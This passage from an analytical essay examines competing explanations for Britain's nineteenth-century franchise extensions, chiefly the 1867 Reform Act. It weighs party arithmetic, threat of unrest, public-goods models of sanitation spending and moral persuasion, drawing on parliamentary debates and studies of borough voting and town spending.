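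Moser and Reeves point out that party loyalty cannot by itself explain why a majority government failed and a minority one succeeded. They argue that debate under the Conservatives covered fewer aspects of reform, which made agreement easier, and support this with a computer analysis of the topics in 2,645 speeches. That may have helped, but the number of seats each party held explains much of the result. The 1865 election had returned 360 Liberals and 298 Conservatives. If everyone voted, just over 30 Liberals could decide either bill by siding with the Conservatives. Those who feared a wide electorate could defeat Gladstone's bill, and a different group who wanted one could pass Disraeli's.

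### Party leaders or crowds?

This arithmetic does not explain why Disraeli wanted a bill at all. *The Politics of Democracy* (Himmelfarb 1966) calls the Act perhaps the decisive event in modern English history. As Moser and Reeves summarise her argument, the party leaders were competing for the credit for reform, and this competition led them to offer more of it. But the Conservatives had helped defeat three government bills to extend the vote between 1851 and 1864, which a party eager for that credit would be unlikely to do.

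Maurice Cowling's 1967 book explains the Act through manoeuvres at Westminster and gives less weight to enthusiasm. He argues that Conservative MPs supported Disraeli because, if his bill failed, the Liberals might return to office and "carry Reform on their own lines". A party could therefore support reform without wanting a large electorate, as long as it preferred its own version to its opponent's.

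Acemoglu and Robinson quote the same passage in support of the threat explanation. In their view, growing unrest had convinced both parties that reform was inevitable, and they were fighting over its terms. If so, unrest explains why there was a Reform Act in 1867, and party competition explains what was in it. This is reasonable, but it depends on crowds having put reform on the agenda. The historian Robert Saunders sees the Act as the end of a twenty-year debate in which governments of both parties proposed reforms, according to *Democracy and the Vote in British politics, 1848-1867*, a review of his book in Reviews in History. He argues that the earlier bills failed largely because MPs could not agree on which reform to have. The party-competition explanation would predict this disagreement, since different reforms would have helped different parties.

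Chase shows that outside pressure for reform was stronger than the Liberal writer John Morley thought when he said that the Act had been "almost trundled through as on a barrow". There were formal reform organisations in at least 282 places outside London. One of these places was Kendal, a town of 12,000 people that had seen only one contested parliamentary election since 1832. Thirty people founded its reform association in a temperance hotel on the day of the Hyde Park disturbance. In October 1866 a rally in Leeds drew between 150,000 and 400,000 people.

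These crowds were large but not very revolutionary. Many marched behind the bands of local volunteer regiments, and skilled workers carried models of ships and engines to show what their trades contributed to the country. When the Reform League returned to Hyde Park in 1867, perhaps 200,000 people came, and John Osborne notes that the police and the troops held in reserve were not needed.

The movement may still have influenced the bill. In April 1867 Robert Meek Carter, a former mill worker who had become a Leeds alderman, went with a Reform League deputation to see Disraeli. He explained that many Yorkshire working men would be unable to vote because they paid their rates through their landlords, and warned that the agitation would continue if the bill passed unchanged. Disraeli accepted Hodgkinson's amendment the following month. The timing suggests that the pressure may have mattered,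 but the amendment also won Disraeli Liberal votes and left Gladstone little room to offer anything more generous. Carter was also threatening more meetings, a much weaker threat than the revolution in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

### Why would Conservatives enfranchise Liberal towns?

Acemoglu and Robinson's main objection to the party-competition explanation is that the Act was a very poor way to win Conservative votes. The party's support was in the countryside, where landowners had great influence over their tenants. Yet by their figures the Act increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs and only 45 per cent in the counties. The Conservatives then lost the election of 1868.

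But parties need seats, and a borough with two MPs still has two after its electorate triples. *Did the Extension of the Franchise Increase the Liberal Vote* (Berlinski and Dewan 2010) covers 113 boroughs whose boundaries and number of seats stayed the same. The Liberals already held 73 per cent of the seats there in 1865, so the Conservatives had few seats there to lose. A transfer of seats from the counties to the growing towns would have hurt them far more. They kept that transfer small by writing the bill themselves, which Acemoglu and Robinson call Disraeli's one triumph. Similarly, after a Liberal government had failed to pass universal male suffrage in Sweden, the Conservatives passed it in 1907 for one chamber of parliament and kept control of the other.

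The Conservatives also had to compare their bill with the one the Liberals would have passed, rather than with no reform at all. Passing reform after Gladstone had failed to do so denied him the credit and exposed the split in his party.

Or Disraeli may have misjudged how the new voters would vote. Some historians think he believed that working men were conservative at heart and would be grateful for the vote. The 1868 election result is weak evidence of what he expected in 1867.

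Only this last reply assumes that a party extends the vote to gain supporters. In the other two, the Conservatives were limiting their losses, which explains the Act's details better than why they had to act. The objection doesn't refute the party-competition explanation, but it leaves a weaker version than the one in which industrialists recruit workers who agree with them.

### How the new voters behaved

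Both sides of this argument assume that the new borough voters helped the Liberals. Berlinski and Dewan tested that assumption in *The political consequences of franchise extension* (2011). The Act more than doubled the electorate in some boroughs and hardly changed it in others. If new voters were more Liberal than old ones, the Liberals should have gained most where the electorate grew most. Comparing boroughs this way removes any swing to the Liberals that was the same everywhere.

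The register is an imperfect guide to who could vote, so Berlinski and Dewan made a second set of estimates. In these they predicted each borough's growth from the size of its electorate in 1832 and its population in 1861.

| Outcome, 1865 to 1868 | Estimated change if the electorate doubled | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per seat | +29% | +45% |
| Share of seats without a contest | −22% | −63% |
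| Share of seats in which the sitting MP stood again | −21% | −68% |
| Liberal share of the vote | +4% | +15% |

The Act made elections more competitive, mostly because more Liberals stood. But neither estimate for the Liberal vote is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the estimated effect on Liberal seats was slightly negative. Berlinski and Dewan conclude that the Liberals would also have won in 1868 under the old rules. The second estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real Liberal gain, and the method would miss any effect that was equal in all boroughs, such as voters everywhere rewarding Gladstone for championing reform. Still, it is no longer safe to say that the Act caused the Conservatives' defeat.

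This weakens Acemoglu and Robinson's objection but gives little support to the theory they were attacking. A party can recruit supporters by extending the vote only if the new voters will vote differently from existing voters, in a way the party can predict. Voting was still public in 1867, so politicians could see how working men who already had the vote used it. *Victorian Voting* (Dewan, Meriläinen and Tukiainen, 2019) examines the published records of individual votes from three places in south-east England. In one of them, Sandwich, 45 per cent of working-class voters chose the Liberals before 1865, compared with 52 per cent of middle-class voters. From 1865 the figures were 56 and 54 per cent. Across the three places, the difference between the classes from 1865 was about 4 percentage points, compared with about 40 in British opinion polls of the 1950s and early 1960s.

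A careful party manager in 1867 would therefore have seen a slight lean towards the Liberals that had appeared only two years earlier. He could not have known which party the new voters would choose, and the Conservatives competed for them. Disraeli hired an agent, John Gorst, to run a new central office and encouraged local associations to form. In 1874 the Conservatives contested 63 seats that Liberals had previously won unopposed, and they won the election.

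## Public goods: widening the electorate to change what politicians offer

Lizzeri and Persico argue that a small electorate gives politicians bad incentives, which hurt many people who already have the vote, and that adding voters changes what every party has to offer to win. Unlike the party-competition explanation, this one works even if the new voters divide evenly between the parties.

A politician can spend public money on favours for chosen supporters, such as jobs, pensions and contracts, or on public goods. Public goods are services that benefit everyone in a place, including people who did not pay for them or who voted for the other side. Sewers, for example, benefit a household by keeping its neighbours' waste off the street, and that household's gain takes nothing away from anyone else.

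The advantage of favours is that politicians can choose who gets them. In a small electorate, a party can give large favours to just enough voters to make a majority. In a large one, the same money split among a majority gives each voter very little, so spending it on a public good such as a sewer wins more votes.

### A worked example

Suppose a country has 600 people with £1 each, and only 300 of them can vote. The winning party will collect all the money and can either spend it on a public good worth £3 to each of the 600 people or give it to anyone it likes.

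The first party promises the public good. The second party hears this before making its own promise. If it promised the public good too, the vote would be tied. Instead it wins by promising slightly more than £3 each to just under 200 voters, almost two thirds of the total, and nothing to anyone else.

The first party could not have done better by promising favours, because the second party would then have taken the money promised to a few voters and used it to offer all the others a little more. By promising the public good, the first party at least keeps a third of the vote.

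If all 600 people can vote, favours still win only about 200 votes, which is now a third of the total. The second party does better by promising the public good as well, so everyone gets it whoever wins.

| | 300 people can vote | All 600 can vote |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that favours can win | About 200 of 300 | About 200 of 600 |
| What the winner provides | Favours | The public good |
| Value to the 200 favoured voters | £3 each | £3 each |
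| Value to the other 100 original voters | Nothing | £3 each |
| Value to the 300 originally excluded | Nothing | £3 each |

No original voter loses from the extension, and 100 of them gain. An original voter who does not know whether the next winner will favour them has a two-in-three chance of £3 under the old rules and is certain of £3 under the new ones, so all 300 have a reason to support reform.

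A partial extension would be enough. Favours can win about 200 votes, a majority of any electorate smaller than 400, and admitting slightly more than 100 of the excluded would bring the electorate above that size. This is an advantage over the simplest threat model, under which partial extensions are hard to explain.

The result depends on how much the public good is worth. If it were worth less than £2 to each person, the 300 voters would be better off sharing the £600. If it were worth more than £4, the £600 would buy favours of that size for fewer than half of the voters, and the public good would win without any reform.

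### Which voters gain

In Lizzeri and Persico's full model, parties can offer a mix of favours and public goods, and voters also care about other things, such as religion or foreign policy. Parties give favours to swing voters, who will most readily change sides in return, so loyal supporters of either party get little. When the electorate grows, parties shift spending towards public goods. Loyal voters gain from this, while swing voters lose some of their favours.

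A majority of existing voters supports extending the vote only if public goods are valuable enough. If public goods are worth nothing, politicians only divide a fixed sum, and every new voter takes a share of it. Lizzeri and Persico prove that in this case all existing voters oppose the extension. Their explanation therefore works only if public goods became more valuable shortly before the reforms.

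A majority can want more public goods and still not get them at an ordinary election, because these voters are loyal to their parties. A party that offered them sewers would win over a few of its opponent's supporters but lose more of the voters who had been receiving favours. For the same reason, neither party has much to gain from proposing to extend the vote. A referendum on it would pass easily, but when it is part of a party's programme, voters have to care enough about future elections to abandon the party they usually support.

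This model applies even if nobody fears the excluded. But once admitted, they have to vote, and do so independently, because parties stop relying on favours only when there are too many votes to buy. If the newcomers stayed at home, the parties would go on buying the same majority as before, and if a landlord controlled their votes, a party could win them all by doing him a favour.

The new voters must also not be much easier to buy than the old ones. Lizzeri and Persico first assume that they are harder to buy, then show that the result can still hold if they are equally easy. Chapman (2018), in *Democratic reform and opposition to government expenditure*, assumes the opposite, that poor voters respond strongly to a little extra income. This seems more realistic for a country where many families struggled to afford food. Lizzeri and Persico would reply that existing voters can choose whom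 to admit and will start with better-off people, who are harder to buy, which is roughly what happened in 1832.

### Cholera and the town councils

According to Lizzeri and Persico, public goods became more valuable in Britain because its cities grew. In the 1820s Manchester's population grew by 47 per cent and Bradford's by 78 per cent. Many cities had unpaved streets, unfiltered water and no connected sewer system. In the 1830s, life expectancy in the large provincial cities was about 29 years, more than ten years below the national figure, although the estimates for this period rely heavily on Glasgow. City wages were higher than rural ones, so poverty alone cannot explain the difference.

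Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32, 62,000 in 1848–49, 20,000 in 1853–54 and 14,000 in 1866–67. Richer people could not escape these epidemics by living in a better district. The statistician William Farr wrote in 1838 that diseases which began in the east end of London travelled west and killed people there too. Like most people at the time, he thought foul air spread disease. The theory was wrong, but it gave wealthy voters much the same reason to pay for drains in poor neighbourhoods as the correct one would have.

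The dates of the four epidemics alone are weak evidence for the explanation. Two coincided with Reform Acts, but the deadliest, in 1848–49, led to no extension of the parliamentary vote.

The old town councils were badly suited to building sewers. Most of them chose their own members and treated the town's property as their own. A royal commission reported in 1835 that some had let land to their members at very low rents, and that many spent the town's money on feasts and salaries for unimportant officials. The Municipal Corporations Act of that year replaced them with councils elected mainly by ratepayers, and required the new councils to use any surplus for the town's benefit.

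This evidence explains why townspeople wanted elected councils. To get them, they also needed more voters in parliamentary elections. The old councils used their money and powers to influence who became an MP, as Lord John Russell told the Commons in 1835, and a Parliament that depended on them was unlikely to abolish them. Joseph Parkes, the secretary of the royal commission, called municipal reform "the steam engine for the Mill built by Parliamentary Reform". The evidence supports the public goods explanation well for the Act of 1832. It is weaker for 1867, because most large towns already had elected councils by then, and it hardly applies to 1884, when most of the new voters lived in the countryside.

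Politicians also understood that larger electorates were harder to buy. In 1822 Russell gave the Commons figures on how MPs had voted on projects he considered wasteful. Among MPs from boroughs with fewer than 500 people, 19 had supported the projects and one had opposed them. Among those from boroughs with more than 5,000, 47 had supported them and 66 opposed them. Russell was arguing for reform and decided himself which projects were wasteful, but the difference is large.

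Gary Cox provides more direct evidence. When bribery in a borough became too widespread, Parliament often moved the borough's boundaries to take in more voters. Parliament was deliberately using the mechanism Lizzeri and Persico describe, though on one borough at a time.

After 1832, voters also mostly stayed with one party. Before then, someone who had voted Tory at one election was almost as likely to vote Whig as Tory at the next. Lizzeri and Persico interpret the change as the end of a system in which votes went to the highest bidder. But the fight over reform had also given the parties something important to disagree about, which could have made voters more loyal whether or not anyone was buying their votes.

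### What governments did with the money

If reform led politicians to offer services instead of favours, public spending should have shifted towards services. Local governments' share of all government spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890. Lizzeri and Persico attribute much of the increase to spending on sewers, clean water and paved streets. Apart from wars, total government spending did not grow as a share of the economy over the same century, so the main change was in what the money was spent on.

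The timing of the rise in spending fits the later reforms better than the first. Social, economic and environmental services took 18 per cent of government spending in 1790 and the same share in 1840, eight years after the first Reform Act. By 1890 their share had nearly doubled. Some of that increase occurred because interest on the national debt fell from 42 to 15 per cent of spending between 1840 and 1890, which would have raised the other shares in any case. But local authorities also asked central government for £84 million in subsidised loans for sanitation between 1871 and 1897, compared with £11 million between 1848 and 1870.

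Acemoglu and Robinson see a different pattern after reform, with higher taxes, more schooling and less inequality. Their strongest evidence for redistribution comes from the laws that Liberal governments passed between 1906 and 1914 to introduce state pensions and insurance against sickness and unemployment. These laws clearly benefited poorer voters, but they came more than twenty years after the Act of 1884.

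The evidence on taxes depends heavily on the years chosen. War raised taxes in the last year of Acemoglu and Robinson's series and the first year of Lizzeri and Persico's. Lizzeri and Persico point out that taxes were still a smaller share of the economy in 1900 than in 1800, but in 1800 Britain was fighting France and taxes were unusually high. Acemoglu and Robinson write that the share more than doubled in the thirty years after 1870 and then doubled again. That is hard to reconcile with their own figures, which show it growing only about 2.3-fold between 1867 and 1927.

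The growth of schooling fits both explanations. In 1870 the state committed to providing schools for all children, and the share of ten-year-olds in full-time education rose from 40 per cent that year to 100 per cent in 1900. Acemoglu and Robinson count this as redistribution towards the poor, but Lizzeri and Persico suggest it may have been closer to a public good, because employers wanted educated workers. Enrolment figures cannot show which motive mattered more.

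Acemoglu and Robinson use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality. It is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. In England and Wales it rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 in 1901. Acemoglu and Robinson warn that the data are not very reliable, and at least one economic historian disputes the pattern. They also describe the numbers as measuring income in one place and earnings in another. If the numbers measure what people earned at work, taxes and benefits cannot have lowered them directly. Schooling could have lowered them by creating more skilled workers, but the coefficient had already fallen to 0.55 by 1881, when children who were ten in 1871 were only twenty.

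Poor relief, the main direct payment to the poor, moved the other way. It peaked at about 2 per cent of national income in 1820 and stayed below 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century. Parliament cut it in 1834, two years after the first Reform Act. That cut does not count against the threat explanation, because the Act had not given the poor a majority of votes. It is harder to reconcile the threat explanation with the fact that poor relief did not recover after 1867 and 1884, although workers gained in ways that do not appear in government budgets. For instance, after 1867 Parliament recognised trade unions and made strikes legal, which probably raised wages.

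Lizzeri and Persico's best evidence is that Parliament narrowed the electorate for the local bodies that paid poor relief while widening it for itself and for town councils. In some parishes anyone could attend the meetings that set poor relief, and crowds of poor people did. Laws passed in 1818–19 and 1834 instead gave extra votes to people with more property, up to six each. People who received poor relief could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918. These rules are more likely to have come from an elite that wanted better services without paying more to the poor than from one that had decided to share its wealth.

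Aidt, Winer and Zhang (2020), in *Franchise Extension and Fiscal Structure in the United Kingdom 1820-1913*, tested more formally whether a wider electorate caused redistribution. They looked for sudden changes in the number of voters and in taxes and spending, and compared the dates with the historical record. If more voters caused more redistribution, a Reform Act should have changed the budget, but a budget reform unrelated to voting should not have changed the electorate. They required both patterns before drawing a conclusion, and found no compelling evidence of redistribution. Central government spending did shift after the Act of 1884, but taxes did not, and the spending result depended on which other influences they controlled for.

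This method cannot measure the size of an effect, and the study ends in 1913, when the Liberal reforms were still new. But the study suggests that for several decades British voters lost much less from reform than the five-person example would predict. They could not have known this in advance. Lord Elcho, who opposed reform in 1866, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich".

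### Did more voters mean more sewers?

National figures cannot show whether a wider electorate caused the rise in spending on public goods, because cities were also growing and getting richer. Comparing towns is a better test. In 1865 the share of men who could vote for the town council ranged from 11 to 82 per cent across boroughs. Much of this variation came from local practice, such as whether officials registered tenants who paid their rates through a landlord.

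Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2010), in *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise*, used data on boroughs in England and Wales in 1868, 1871 and 1886. They found that spending on water, sewers and streets was higher where few or many men could vote than where a moderate number could. In the 2008 version of their paper, which covers about 75 boroughs, spending was lowest where about 40 per cent of men had the vote.

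Their explanation is a conflict between two groups. Large manufacturers and professionals wanted to spend, partly because industry needed clean water and healthy workers. Shopkeepers, small landlords and small manufacturers wanted to save, because the local property tax fell heavily on them. When the second group gained the vote, it took control of the council and cut spending, which historians call retrenchment. When working men gained the vote, they sided with the wealthy and spending rose again.

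If this is right, the middle class blocked better services once it had the vote, which is a serious problem for Lizzeri and Persico's argument that the urban middle class wanted reform in order to get them.

Chapman (2018) reaches a different conclusion about who opposed spending. Until 1894, property owners in many smaller towns could have up to twelve votes each in council elections, and voting was public. A national law then gave each household one vote and introduced the secret ballot. Chapman compared spending between 1883 and 1902 in 321 of these towns and 120 broadly similar towns that already had the newer system.

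After 1894, spending per person grew more slowly in the affected towns than in the others. The effect was concentrated in towns where the elite had been mainly middle-class, which Chapman identified by counting households with one servant and households with more. In those towns, spending was lower by almost 20 per cent of the average. In towns with a richer elite, the reform had no clear effect. The affected towns were much more industrial than the unaffected ones, but spending had followed similar paths in both groups before 1894.

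Both the richest and the poorest voters may prefer low taxes. Everyone paid local tax at the same rate on the value of their home, so rich people paid the most. Poor people paid less but had far more urgent uses for the money. Families with incomes up to twice the poverty line spent about 85 per cent of their income on food, clothing, rent and fuel. In Toxteth, near Liverpool, a council that favoured spending won in 1877 even though most voters opposed it, because wealthier people had several votes each.

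Chapman's *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England* uses a larger dataset, covering 150 towns from 1867 to 1900. Spending on public goods rose as the vote spread from the rich to the middle class, peaked when about half of men could vote, and fell as the vote spread further. In towns with the widest electorates, spending was below the peak by up to a quarter of a typical town's spending. Spending also grew more slowly in towns where national reforms between 1869 and 1878 had increased the proportion of voters who were poor.

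This is almost the reverse of what Aidt, Daunton and Dutta found. Chapman repeated their analysis and attributes the difference to having more towns and more years of data. Chapman's result is probably more reliable, since it uses annual figures for twice as many towns. Both studies assume that, after adjusting for things like population growth, the remaining differences in who could vote were unrelated to how much a town needed to spend.

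Chapman's results support Lizzeri and Persico's explanation of why the vote was extended to the middle class, but count against the same explanation for extending it to the poor. About half of the towns already had more than half of their men on the register before the reforms of 1869, and about three quarters did afterwards. So in most places, adding more voters would have slowed the building of sewers. The large rise in local spending after 1870 must have happened mostly for other reasons, and partly in spite of the new voters.

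The town studies do not test whether a wider electorate leads politicians to replace favours for chosen voters with public goods, as in Lizzeri and Persico's model. After 1835 the law required town councils to spend their surplus on the town, and councils could not pay poor relief, so the main alternative to a sewer was a lower tax bill. More voters could still have reduced favours in Parliament, even if they did not increase town spending on sewers.

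If poor voters oppose high spending, rich people who want low taxes have a reason to enfranchise them, so that together they can outvote the middle class. Chapman suggests that this may help explain why Disraeli supported such a wide extension in 1867. The Act would then have been an attempt to get less from government, the opposite of what Lizzeri and Persico propose. But Chapman's evidence is about how town councils behaved after the poor gained the vote, and it doesn't show how Disraeli expected them to vote.

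## Moral persuasion: the case that voters were convinced

On 11 May 1864 the Commons debated a reform that few people outside Parliament were asking for. Edward Baines, a Liberal MP from Leeds, wanted to lower the property qualification in boroughs from £10 to £6, which would have given the vote to some of the better-off working men. One opponent counted fourteen petitions for reform in 1861, two in 1862 and none in 1863 (Hansard, *House Of Commons*). McGowan (2021) describes the bill's chance of success as negligible. Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, spoke for it anyway, on moral grounds.

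This moment looks as much like conviction as any in British reform, but the moral claim he made was narrower than its most famous sentence suggests.

### Gladstone, Mill and the Chartists

Gladstone estimated that fewer than one working man in fifty had the vote. His main argument was that anyone who wanted to exclude the other forty-nine should have to show that they were unworthy or incapable. His opponents thought reformers should have to show why the constitution needed changing. Gladstone accepted only personal unfitness and political danger as grounds for keeping a man out.

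He had evidence that working men were fit to vote. Lancashire's mill workers had stayed patient and orderly in the winter of 1862, when the American Civil War had cut off supplies of cotton. Working men in Rochdale were running successful cooperative shops. The day before the debate, a large engineers' union had asked him to make it easier to deposit its money with the government, which suggested that its members trusted the state.

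Political danger was the larger exception. Gladstone wanted working men to make up about a third of town voters, and conceded that his opponents would have had a point if the bill had made working men two thirds of them. When Conservatives accused him of supporting universal suffrage, he published the speech with a preface explaining that the sentence had to be read with its exceptions, according to The Spectator's *Mr. Gladstone's Pamphlet*. On this reasoning, a class could be too numerous to admit even if every man in it was fit to vote.

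Mill (1861) argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* that even well-meaning rulers overlook people who have no vote, because rulers are busy and attend first to the people they cannot safely ignore. He thought the Parliament of his day sincerely wanted to help the working class, and was if anything too generous. Yet he doubted that a single leading member of either House believed strikers might have a reasonable case.

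Mill also thought that excluding people from the vote was wrong in itself. He argued that the state owes people a say because it makes them pay taxes and obey its laws, and may make them fight. He thought nobody should be denied the vote except through their own fault, and that a person's sex was as irrelevant as their hair colour.

Mill still attached conditions to the vote. Voters would have to copy out a sentence and do a sum in front of the registrar, pay some tax directly, and have gone about five years without poor relief. Graduates, bankers, foremen and others whose work he took as a sign of intelligence would get extra votes, though never enough to outvote everyone else. He wanted everyone to have a voice, but he feared that manual workers, as the majority, would otherwise make laws in the interest of their own class.

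People without the vote made the claim with fewer qualifications. Chartism was a working-class movement of the 1830s and 1840s that demanded the vote for all men, a secret ballot and four other changes to elections. The signatories of its first national petition, reprinted in Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *Chartism*, pointed out that the state never excused a man from taxes or military service because he was poor or ignorant. They concluded, "We perform the duties of freemen; we must have the privileges of freemen."

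A second petition arrived in 1842 with 3,315,752 signatures. Hansard records that its signatories called the vote an "inherent, indubitable, and constitutional right" of every adult man of sound mind who was not a convict. They made no exception for political danger, and warned that "violence or revolution" might follow if Parliament ignored them. Their supporters asked the Commons to hear the petitioners in person, and a speaker in Hansard cited the petitioners against the slave trade whom it had heard in 1789, but the Commons refused.

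### Robert Lowe's answer

Gladstone had called the franchise a debt. Lowe, who led the Liberal rebels against the 1866 bill, replied that the state owes nobody a vote. If the vote were a debt, he said in April 1866, according to Hansard, every fit man without one would be a creditor, every delay would be an injustice, and nobody would need to ask what the new voters would do with their power. He had told MPs in March, in a speech printed in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, that government "does not deal with justice" but "deals with expediency". He thought the vote was a means to good government, meaning public order and a balance in which no class could tyrannise over another. If admitting fit men would upset that balance, he believed Parliament should leave them out.

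He also predicted that a lower qualification would first bring more corruption, because bribery, drunkenness and ignorance were, he said, to be found at the bottom of the electorate and not the top. Then working men would discover that they were a majority, organise through their trade unions and vote for their own interests. The government had tried to avoid a working-class majority by choosing a £7 threshold, which would give the boroughs 330,000 working-class voters and 360,000 others. A £6 threshold would have given working men the majority, with 428,000 votes to 362,000. Lowe pointed out that rents were rising, so working men would become the majority anyway.

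Lowe had also caught the reformers in a mistake. New official figures showed that 126,000 working men already had the vote. By the figures Lowe quoted, that was about a quarter of borough voters, whereas Gladstone in 1864 had put working men at less than a tenth of the electorate. Lowe saw no need for a bill if prosperity was already giving the best working men the vote. This was a fair objection to Gladstone, but it does little to weaken Mill's argument, because a man without a vote is no better represented when his neighbour gets one.

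Lowe and Gladstone disagreed less than they seemed to. Both thought danger could justify excluding men who were fit to vote, but they disagreed about how dangerous working men were. Gladstone said that working men who already had the vote tended to follow their landlords and employers, and that resentment at being excluded was most likely to unite the class. The limited evidence favours him, since the local voting records that Dewan, Meriläinen and Tukiainen examined show little difference between the classes.

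### How an argument can change a vote

The easiest way to persuade people is to show them that they are not following their own principles. Gladstone observed that the £10 line gave the vote to the lowest part of the middle class but not to the top of the working class, and asked whether the second group was really inferior to the first. Baines read out statements by Conservative MPs who favoured votes for educated working men, and said that a standard guide to MPs listed more than sixty Conservatives with similar sympathies.

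An appeal to consistency has no obvious stopping point. One opponent asked Baines what he would say to the man whose house was worth £5, or £4, or £3. He meant this as a reason to refuse, but he also predicted the later Acts reasonably well.

New facts can also change minds. Baines told the Commons that one person in 17 in England and Wales attended day school in 1818, one in 11 in 1833 and one in 6.4 in 1861, though the 1861 count included children taught privately. Newspapers sold about 39 million copies across the United Kingdom in 1831, and by 1864 London's papers alone sold 205 million a year. An MP who thought working men too ignorant to vote in 1832 could therefore support reform in 1864 without changing his values.

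That works only if ignorance was his real objection. Some of Baines's opponents accepted that working people had become better educated and more prosperous, but then asked why anyone would change a constitution under which workers were doing so well. People who switch objections this easily probably had another reason from the start.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives more weight to honour. In *The Honor Code* (2010) he argues that people knew the case against duelling and foot-binding long before they gave them up, and that they stopped when the practices began to seem shameful. MPs in the 1860s often talked about honour. Baines reminded Liberals that they had promised reform at the last election, and Gladstone said that Parliament's handling of the question since 1851 had done nothing for its honour. Lowe replied that an MP's first duty was to the country, and that one whose pledges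 conflicted with it should get out of that position rather than vote for a bad law. But the shame in these speeches came mostly from breaking promises, not from excluding people. It gave an MP a reason to vote for some reform, but no guide to how large it should be.

The political scientist Neta Crawford describes a slower process in *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002), a study of the end of colonial rule. In her account, campaigners first make an accepted practice look abnormal, then make it look illegitimate, and finally offer an alternative that governments can write into law. This can take decades, and a speech that wins no votes may still contribute. Gladstone hoped for something similar in 1864. He expected no sudden change but thought debates in Parliament would gradually educate the public. Crawford's account is plausible but hard to test on a single country, because any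 failed campaign can be counted as an early stage of a successful one.

### Why the powerful need contradicting

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in a 2014 lecture on British abolitionism that people who hold power over others reason badly about it, because they have an interest in thinking they deserve it and rarely have to listen to anyone who disagrees. In her view, the people under their power have to contest it by argument, petition or open resistance, because the powerful will not correct their reasoning by reflecting more among themselves. Mill made much the same point in his remark about strikes.

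Gladstone described being persuaded on a small point by a delegation of London working men. They told him that they resented Parliament's failure to extend the vote. He answered that Parliament had done little partly because working men seemed not to care. They replied that after the repeal of the Corn Laws, which had taxed imported grain, they had begun to trust Parliament and had given up political agitation, as they had been told to. They had spent their evenings improving their minds instead. Gladstone told the Commons that he could no longer treat their silence as indifference.

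If Anderson is right, persuasion and pressure are hard to separate, because the same crowd can teach one MP something and frighten another. A petition with three million signatures shows MPs that people want the vote and also that they can organise.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that people are more receptive to outsiders' moral claims when they feel secure, and less receptive when outsiders seem to bring violence, disease or competition for scarce resources. Their view implies that elites will share power when they are comfortable and repress when they are frightened, which is nearly the opposite of the threat explanation.

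Gladstone gave a similar account of recent history. He said that after 1815 governments remembered the French Revolution and treated the masses as enemies. When a London crowd attacked the Prince Regent's carriage in 1817, the government suspended habeas corpus, the protection against imprisonment without trial. By 1864, he argued, working men trusted the law, and Parliament could safely trust them. Baines also thought that calm and prosperous times were best for reform. Yet the Commons rejected his bill in a calm year and passed a far wider one in 1867, after a slump and the disturbance in Hyde Park. Security may have made MPs more willing to think well of working men, but it was not enough to make them extend the vote.

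### Old ideas and late reforms

Acemoglu and Robinson's main objection is about timing. Educated Europeans were reading Rousseau and Thomas Paine by the early decades of the century. If those ideas changed the minds of elites, it is hard to explain why they took so long, and especially why they persuaded the Swedish and German elites so much later than the British and French ones. Reform followed industrialisation, inequality and unrest much more closely than it followed the spread of these ideas. Acemoglu and Robinson make an exception for women's suffrage, where they think changing values mattered most because little redistribution was at stake.

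One reply, which Appiah makes about duelling, is that people can hear an argument without accepting it. But a defender of moral persuasion then has to explain why people accepted the argument when they did. Without that explanation, the defender could call anything that happened in the year of the reform "conviction".

A better reply is that Gladstone's argument depended on facts that had changed. He and Lowe agreed that unfit people should not vote. Someone who held that principle and accepted Baines's figures on schooling could have opposed a wide electorate in 1832 and supported one in 1867. Industrialisation brought towns, newspapers and schools as well as unrest, so reform would follow it under this explanation too, and the pattern that Acemoglu and Robinson describe does not clearly favour theirs. However, this reply cannot explain the exact date, because schooling improved gradually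 and nothing about it changed between the defeat of one bill in June 1866 and the success of another in July 1867.

Germany is also a doubtful example of a country that extended the vote late, because its men could vote long before elected politicians controlled the government. Its case still does not support moral persuasion, since Bismarck's reasons for giving men the vote were hardly moral.

The Chartists' failure is hard to explain by either persuasion or threats. In 1842 they had a moral argument, millions of signatures and a warning of violence, but Parliament gave them nothing. Twenty-five years later, after protests by much more orderly crowds, it passed a wide reform. Those who favour persuasion can argue that MPs had come to picture working men as Lancashire's patient mill workers rather than as rioters. Those who favour threats can argue that the government of 1842 knew it could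 put down a rising.

Acemoglu and Robinson's other objection is that elites were forced to give way. The final Commons debate on the 1867 bill supports them, at least for the Conservatives. According to Hansard, Viscount Cranborne, who had resigned from Derby's cabinet over reform, complained that no minister had explained why the government had abandoned every safeguard in its own bill. He said the real persuasion had gone on in the lobbies, in "something like a panic", and the only public excuse he had heard was that the pot was boiling over. He then read out an 1865 speech in which Disraeli opposed Baines's £6 proposal and doubted that democracy would suit the country.

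Cranborne was a bitter opponent, so he had reason to make his former colleagues look unprincipled. Still, it is hard to find a moral argument that Conservatives first heard between the summers of 1866 and 1867. Persuasion is a much better explanation of why some Liberals wanted a wide electorate, and Disraeli needed only a few dozen of them to carry his bill. Moral conviction could therefore have helped decide the outcome even if most MPs did not share it.

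### Did values change after the vote?

Another objection is that the moral change was real but mostly came after the vote was extended. Politicians stop insulting people whose votes they need, and a candidate in a borough with a working-class majority could hardly repeat what Lowe had said about drunkenness and bribery. Children who grow up with a wide electorate take it for granted. Even those who lost the argument have reason to accept the result. Cranborne predicted that working men would use their majority for themselves, but he said in the same speech that every good citizen should now try to make sure that trust in the people was justified.

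Mill's own theory gives this objection some support. He thought taking part in politics teaches manual workers to see how distant events affect them and to feel that they belong to a larger community. If he was right, some of the fitness that Gladstone wanted to see before giving men the vote would appear only after they had it.

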